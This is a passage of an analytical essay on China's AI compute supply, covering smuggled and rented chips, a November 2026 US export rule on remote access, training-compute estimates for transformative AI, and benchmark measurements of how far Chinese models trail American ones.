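| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Yes | Smuggled 16% and rented 36% of China's compute |
| IFP, for the end of 2026 | Yes | Smuggled about 20%, rented nearly 25% |
| Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, through 2025 | No | Smuggled about a third |
| Epoch AI's customs data, since 2022 | No | China has about 10% of the world's compute |

Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share, a third, is higher than IFP's estimate of a fifth mostly because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. Epoch AI counts 660,000 smuggled H100e in a total of about 1.9 million. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100e raises that total to about 2.9 million and lowers the smuggled share to 23%.

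The disagreement about renting is also smaller than it seems. If ChinaTalk's estimate used King's 670,000 for rented chips and Epoch AI's 660,000 for smuggled ones, its total would hardly change, at 2.7 million. Renting and smuggling would then each make up about a quarter of the total, which is close to IFP's shares. Analysts know China's total somewhat better than they know how much of it comes from each source.

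That total is now out of date. Chinese companies made about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, which brings legal purchases and domestic production to about 2.5 million even without any H200s. Based on IFP's shares, these two sources supply a little over half of China's compute, so China's total would be about 4.5 million. If all 900,000 approved chips were H200s and arrived, it would be about 6 million. The world's stock may have reached 50 million, if it grew 2.6-fold as Epoch AI's estimate for 8-bit compute suggests. China would then be able to use 9–12% of it, down from 14%. These figures combine estimates from different groups, so they could easily be off by a third. But China's compute very likely grew quickly in 2026 while its share of the world's fell.

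Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. So although foreign chips have let Chinese labs keep competing, China still has far less compute than the United States.

### The rule of November 2026

The US government moved to restrict renting on November 19, 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center outside the US that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, the same way.

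BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

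This limit is very low for a frontier lab. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to train Grok 4. Tencent's deal in Japan is for about 45 times the limit.

BIS also tried to block the obvious ways around it:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't split a big cluster into small pieces on paper.
- The rule covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that bought them for other customers needs a license before it gives Chinese companies more than the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
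- A middleman in a third country can't rent the chips, train a model and hand it to a Chinese company. The law firm Jones Day points this out in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license whatever the chips are for, unless the buyer is an American company that meets the reporting rules.

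The one exception covers systems that recommend products or posts to users. ByteDance could presumably use the exception for TikTok's feed, but not for training its Doubao models.

Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. BIS confirmed the deadline of February 17, 2027, in guidance on December 1 and said it would decide applications case by case, according to Lin. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that operators must have the license by then, and that applying isn't enough. It also says the rule is unclear on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. If it applies separately, a data center could serve many small Chinese users but still couldn't rent any one of them enough chips for a frontier model.

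### Early effects

Lin reports that Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Reuters' sources said on November 26 that it was behind schedule. One of them said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Lin also reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

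The rule can't be the only reason for Z.ai's delay. The model was due the month the rule came out, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until February to get their licenses. American labs have also become better at stopping Chinese labs from training on their models' outputs. Chan told Lin that this affects some labs sooner, because they use the outputs for the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing rented chips mostly hurts the long initial training of a new flagship.

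Within days of the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when they began leasing abroad. Alibaba warned investors that it could affect plans for data centers in other countries. Hürriyet Daily News reported both statements. The warnings are probably sincere, because executives have good reason not to alarm shareholders, though they also have some reason to blame Washington for delays they expect anyway.

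Bankers also began to reconsider a plan to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would have bought to serve ByteDance, a person familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. Losing financing could matter more than any penalty, because a data center operator borrows against years of future rent, and few banks will lend if the main customer might become illegal to serve.

Companies that build products on existing models have noticed very little effect from the chip shortages. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that few of them train their own models and that those that do don't need the best chips.

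### Whether the rule will hold

Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most" rented compute for Chinese labs. The best reason to believe this is that large clusters are hard to hide. A frontier lab needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, and the operator has to buy them, power them and replace them in a few years. An operator that ignores the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips would ruin a company whose whole business is renting them out. Nvidia also told operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Malaysia plans to make its data centers disclose their chip imports and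 power use.

Chinese companies can still lease data centers inside the US despite the rule, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Some labs are already looking for compute in the US and Europe through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. Insiders told Hindustan Times that this would be risky and that clusters big enough to train a new model would be hard to find. Renting in the US would also expose a Chinese lab to American surveillance, which is probably why most avoided it before.

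BIS may not have the legal power to ban renting computing capacity to Chinese companies. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider didn't ship anything to the user. It also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it more authority over such services. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out this history. BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". An operator that went to court could cite BIS's earlier advice. But BIS also decides whether that operator gets more chips, so a challenge may be slow to come.

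Political pressure could end the rule sooner than a court could. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS (2026), and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned from Nvidia. If he is right, the rule may lose support as the controversy fades. Beijing has threatened to respond, and the Trump administration has already reversed one chip ban, on the H20, within three months. BIS will decide on licenses case by case, so it could also let a lot of rented compute continue without changing the rule.

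If the rule does hold, some of the demand will turn to smuggling, which was less necessary when companies could legally rent the same chips remotely. After Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. The new license requirement for the five countries should make smuggling harder than it was then. But enforcement is thin. CNAS calculated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

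The rest of the demand will go to Chinese chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. In the AFP report in The Straits Times, Bob Chen, the Shanghai investor, called the rule and the American measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term, but said the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch.

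But however determined China is, its factories won't make more chips while they are short of memory. If China rents about a quarter of 4.5 million H100 equivalents, replacing the rented chips would take about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, which is everything Chinese chip companies made in 2026. Chinese customers already want more chips than those companies can make. The replacements would also be slower and harder to train on, since the rented chips are mostly Nvidia's newest and already sit in large clusters. Labs that have adapted their models to Huawei's chips, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, will find the switch easier. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, according to Paul Triolo, so they could lose the most in February.

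## How much computing power transformative AI would take

Chinese companies can use about 4.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), which would be plenty for transformative AI on some estimates and far too few on others. Even the computing power used to train today's models surprised people in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic's figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure.

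Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that took more. Nesov also guesses that the run Anthropic has put off until January will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The disclosure weakens the simplest argument from chips, that China lacks the compute to train a frontier model at all. But a lab uses only a small part of its computing power for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic could use the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At a realistic 40% of their top speed, those chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

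### What the compute buys

A language model begins with pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. More compute allows a larger model and more text, which improves the predictions. Developers call the remaining error the loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Grok 4 is still the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, but labs keep most of their compute figures secret.

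Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability and GPT-4o scored only 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored 137. These figures come from Kaplan's article, as summarized in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning. Its pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

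Models like o1 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so these scores can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. It couldn't separate the causes either, because developers had changed several things within a few months.

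Long reasoning takes compute every time someone uses the model. Lennart Heim gave an example in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast from around the end of 2024. If a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, its chips are busy for ten times as long, and nobody else can use them in the meantime. Agents can keep chips busy for hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

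Automated AI research, which has already started, needs compute both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI doing research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how close the company is to running short of compute for experiments.

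### How labs divide it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American labs were using for all purposes at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
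| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve around a billion users and the rest for research and development, which includes training. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, and most of that compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI.

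Labs run so many experiments because a large training run commits a lot of money to one method. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it spends heavily on a run. Grok 4 may be an example of a large run that started too early. Its developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had found.

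Even the richest labs have to choose between these uses. CNAS reported that Anthropic limited customers' use of Claude at busy times in 2026, and found that more efficient models had not reduced total demand for compute. Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

### Estimates of the requirement

The best-known estimate of the computing power transformative AI would take is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report from 2020. Cotra estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over a billion seconds (32 years). A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore need only about 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, Cotra supposed that developers might have to repeat the whole of evolution, and put the computation done by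 all the nervous systems in its history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between them, which started from a model comparable to the brain and used machine learning results to estimate how much training it would need. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, since it would soon produce the other capabilities needed. By November 2026 she was working at METR and said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

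The highest of Cotra's 2020 estimates now look much too high. If models trained on roughly 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP can account for most of a doubling in a leading lab's speed, transformative AI seems very unlikely to need a trillion times more compute. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's estimates assumed 2020 algorithms, which needed more compute to get the same result.

Another method is to extend the growth trend in the largest training runs to the date when someone expects transformative AI. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, it will reach about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in July 2028. Growth of four to six times a year gives a range of 3 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. The world would have enough chips for this. Epoch AI projects that the number of AI chips will rise from about 20 million in 2026 to 200 million at the end of 2028, according to Satariano, Mozur and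 colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

The trend could still slow down. About a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 came from making them longer, and Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer after 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Their share was probably 15–20% at the end of 2025. Once they have most of it, growing fourfold a year would require global spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

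The more serious weakness is that the trend gives the size of the largest training run on a given date, which may have little to do with how much computing power transformative AI needs. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a model's ability is less closely tied to the size of its training run than forecasters thought.

The AI Futures Project instead models how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, the leading company builds data centers that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. But the arrival of transformative AI in the model depends on how quickly a lab turns compute into better algorithms, not on reaching a fixed amount of compute. The AI Futures Project cites OpenAI's spending, which is six times as high on compute as on staff, as evidence that compute limits this algorithmic progress more than talent does. *My picture of the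 present in AI* also treats researchers and compute for experiments as separate inputs to better algorithms, and estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of all AI progress.

A compute shortage would slow a lab more if AI did the research. In the rough formula used earlier for the AI Futures Project's argument about talent, a lab with as many researchers as its rival but a fifth of the compute progresses at about 42% of the rival's speed. That assumes human researchers, whose number doesn't depend on chips. If AI does the research, the lab can also run only a fifth as many researchers of the same quality, and by the same formula its speed falls to 20% of its rival's. In practice the lab could still copy some of its rival's ideas, but good human researchers would make up for less of a chip shortage than they do now.

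Someone who expects transformative AI by about 2028 could reasonably estimate that the training run will take 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP. The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, so whether China has enough chips depends on where in the range the requirement falls.

### One large run

Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s in one data center. In the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training, each can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the lab manages 40% of that on average. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

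100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is at least three times what most of the 2026 Claude models took, and about 70% of what Grok 4 took. The table shows how many chips other runs would need under the same assumptions, compared with China's total.

| Training run | FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days | Share of China's 4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 29,000 | under 1% |
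| The example above | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 3% |
| Anthropic's next model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 430,000 | 10% |
| The run in *AI 2027* | 10²⁸ | 2.9 million | 64% |
| Trend for July 2028 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 18 million | 400% |

The conversion is approximate because H100e figures count 8-bit operations. It works for an H100, which does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Nesov, so a Rubin does less than half as much 16-bit arithmetic as the conversion gives. Since Rubins go mostly to American companies, H100e figures somewhat exaggerate the American advantage for labs that still train in 16 bits.

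China has enough chips for a run of the size that produced today's models. The chips that Tencent rents in Japan could alone do a little more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, though Tencent could lose them under the November rule on rented compute. A lab would need about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, or 24 SuperPoDs, to match the 100,000 H100s in the example. Huawei makes enough chips for that, if the lab can get them and make them work together.

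A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be much harder. It would use almost two-thirds of China's chips for more than three months, and those chips are in many places and belong to many companies. Heim expected export controls to affect individual runs more as clusters grew. He estimated China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s. That is about 70% of the 910Cs Huawei is making in 2026.

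### Experiments and users

In 2025 Heim compared a country's AI chips to a company's production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units, try out many new products or spread its costs as widely as a larger competitor. He argued that export controls therefore do more damage to a whole AI industry than to any one flagship model.

A lab's research and development can take far more compute than a single training run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e for research and development. Over a year, at 40% of top speed, those chips would do about 10²⁸ operations, enough for 30 training runs like the one in the example. Giving one Chinese lab the same compute for research and development would take about a fifth of all the compute China can use at the end of 2026. Giving five labs as much as the five American labs had for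 all purposes would take 6.1 million H100e, a third more than China's total.

In May, Epoch AI expected the computing power of both OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would put OpenAI at around 7 million H100e by the end of the year. If OpenAI still uses half of that for its users, serving a billion people in the same way would take more than three-quarters of China's compute. Chinese companies could reach as many people with less compute by using smaller models that reason more briefly, but the users would get a weaker service.

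Lin Junyang said at the Beijing summit that serving customers takes most of Alibaba's compute, which is the best direct evidence from inside a large Chinese lab. According to Mint, he guessed that a Chinese company had a 20% chance or less of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years.

Lin didn't say exactly how Alibaba divides its compute, but the division matters. For example, if an American lab has five times as much compute as Alibaba and uses half of it for research, while Alibaba uses a quarter of its own, the American lab has ten times as much compute for research. Alibaba has still continued to train flagship models. Heim's account explains both facts well.

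Alibaba's position is partly a choice, though. It runs a large cloud business and could turn customers away to free up chips for research. DeepSeek did something similar in November 2026 when it restricted its chatbot. A lab that does this loses revenue and, as Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk, data for training its next model. A lab with rich backers or government money could accept those losses for a year or two, which might be long enough if transformative AI is close.

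Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, raised a different doubt on the same podcast. Chips were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in the US in 2024, which is odd if China was short of them. He thought this might mean demand in China was lower than people expected. This argument is weaker now that Chinese chip designers can't meet demand even after raising their prices.

Heim concluded that Americans should worry less about Chinese labs matching their models and more about putting AI to use throughout the economy. His argument also matters for which country reaches transformative AI first. If discovering how to build it takes thousands of experiments, a chip shortage can stop China from making the discovery even if China has enough chips for the final training run. The same shortage would hinder a Chinese lab much less if it only had to repeat, some months later, what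 an American lab had shown to work.

### If a new method needs far less

Cotra's lowest estimate, 10²⁴ operations, is the most striking reason to think that compute might not decide who reaches transformative AI first. The 100,000 H100s in the example could do that many in about seven hours. The human brain shows that learning can be roughly that efficient, at least in a learner already shaped by evolution. Nobody knows whether researchers will soon find a method that comes close.

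Smaller savings are already arriving. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports. In May, Anthropic's policy paper had stressed that most gains historically came from using more compute. Both claims benefit Anthropic, since McCandlish's presents the company as unusually efficient and the policy paper's supported controls on its Chinese competitors. But McCandlish also used the figure he gave, that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, to argue for rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes his claim more believable.

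McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research, which fits Anthropic's earlier argument that labs need experiments to find better algorithms. On ChinaTalk, Heim asked whether breakthroughs come to people in the shower or from hundreds of experiments, and thought they often came from large-scale experiments. METR's study is consistent with either answer, since Anthropic has both a lot of compute and many good researchers.

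Heim granted that a new architecture that didn't rely heavily on compute would make the current export controls ineffective, though he thought a great deal would have to change first. backslashN has a related worry about proposed international agreements to slow AI down. Many of them depend on monitoring large clusters, so they would fail if small clusters were enough to build transformative AI.

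American labs could also use a very efficient method, and on more chips, so whether it favored China would depend on who found it. China has roughly a tenth of the world's compute, so its chance of finding the method is about one in ten if such discoveries come in proportion to computing power. The chance is a lot higher if they come in proportion to good researchers.

A Chinese lab that found a way to train transformative AI with 10²⁶ FLOP could get there first without a large stock of chips. The training run would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, so the lab would have to keep its method secret only while it tested the method and finished the run. Secrecy would be a change for labs such as DeepSeek, which became known for publishing their methods.

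## How far behind Chinese models are, and whether efficiency and copying can close the gap

Chinese companies can use only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet their best models are somewhere between two and ten months behind the best American ones. Analysts all measure the gap by finding how long ago an American model first scored as high as a given Chinese model. Their estimates vary widely because they test different abilities and disagree about which dates to compare.

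### The measurements

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every leading model on this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

A few points of error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Epoch AI (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. The first American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But Epoch AI thinks the true score could be as low as 148.4, which OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed in August 2025. In that case the lag would be more than eight months.

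The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and gave 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Two months later, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026),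 Z.ai's new model performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured the lag only for hacking, and it warns that the results can't be extended to other abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on short tasks, and a model from almost seven months earlier at attacking simulated company networks. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

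In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, measured the lag with an index of progress over time from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He counted back from the day a model's weights became public. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days after an American model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, first scored as high on the index.

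In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated a score on Epoch AI's index for Kimi K3, the model Moonshot announced in July.

| Who measured | What they tested | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best Chinese models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
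| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | General ability | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |

Some of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. This currently makes little difference, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model in Artificial Analysis's rankings.

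### Why the measurements disagree

For Kimi K3 alone, estimates of the lag range from just over a month to about six months. Using Artificial Analysis's main index, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Raschka got three months from the same firm's progress index. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, gave a median guess of six months in *On Kimi K3*.

The estimated gap probably depends most on the choice of benchmarks. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, and eight months behind on CAISI's. Both sets of results can be accurate. V4 scored 96–97% on competition math problems, about the same as GPT-5.5, but those problems have become too easy to separate the best models. On PortBench, a non-public CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The Council on Foreign Relations'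 *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, a larger gap than its published benchmarks suggest.

Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. Z.ai ranked the model's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, so it has some stake in these results. But it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek's V4 before seeing the scores, and it reproduced the company's own result on one public test.

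*How far behind are open models?*, by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used 17 benchmarks to estimate that open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which is evidence that the gap has not been narrowing steadily. In the Hindustan Times article *China is having another AI moment*, Tveit Ihle said that Chinese labs appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

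In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its main index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best closed model's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, which involves working in a computer terminal, but it scored 34% on scientific research tasks, where the leader scored 63%. Private tests are a better guide to who will build transformative AI first, because such a system would have to do a lot of work that nobody had prepared it for.

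Delays in publishing weights matter less. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, so measuring the lag from the weights' release instead of the announcement adds at most 11 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already on Artificial Analysis's new index on October 27, eight days before its weights came out.

A bigger problem with dates is that the lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so measuring only on release days captures it at its smallest. The 64-day lag that Raschka gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days by December 3. Moonshot was 95 days behind on the same index when the weights of Kimi K3 came out. Just before it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, its best open model was more than six months behind.

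The measurements also leave out unreleased models. Some Anthropic employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, although the version may have changed before Anthropic announced it in April. Fable 5, a public model of about the same ability, came out in June. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the progress index within five months of Fable 5's release, but about eight months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American labs do much more safety testing before release, which could hide another month of their lead.

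Even with the right dates, a lag in months is a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. The average gap on Epoch AI's index in early 2026 was four months, or 8 points, but OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A short lag can accompany a large gap in points because scores rise in jumps. The best Chinese model may have just matched an American model from four months ago when a much better American one comes out.

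Progress has also sped up. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks almost three times as long. If the doubling time were eight months, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.7 times as long. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that each month now represents more progress.

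The usual method measures how long ago American labs were where Chinese labs are today. Forecasting who will reach a given level first also requires estimating how long Chinese labs will take to reach where American labs are now. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the first measure, but Moonshot would need 8.6 months to match Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April, or 11 months going by the trend for all Chinese labs. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result suggests that Moonshot matched it in about seven months, though on a different index that is more favorable to Chinese models.

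China currently lags by roughly four to eight months in general ability, and probably by closer to eight on unfamiliar work. Its lag in hacking is similar in months, but the difference in performance looks large. In the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), Kimi K3 made 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* more recently measured the lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index for hacking.

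### Doing more with less compute

Chinese labs can build strong models with few chips, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, released half a year earlier, scored 147 and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times as much.

That comparison overstates Moonshot's efficiency, because Grok 4 used its compute unusually inefficiently. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI calls both American compute figures speculative. None of the compute figures include experiments, or any compute that Chinese labs benefited from indirectly by training on the outputs of American models.

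Some of the difference is due to time, because better algorithms let every lab do more with the same compute. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 and scored 126. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth as much, and scored 137. If V3 had only equaled GPT-4's score, the compute needed for a given score would have fallen about 2.5-fold a year. V3 scored much higher, so the actual fall was faster. A lab that releases a model half a year later can use half a year of this progress without having made it, as long as it can find out how the algorithms improved.

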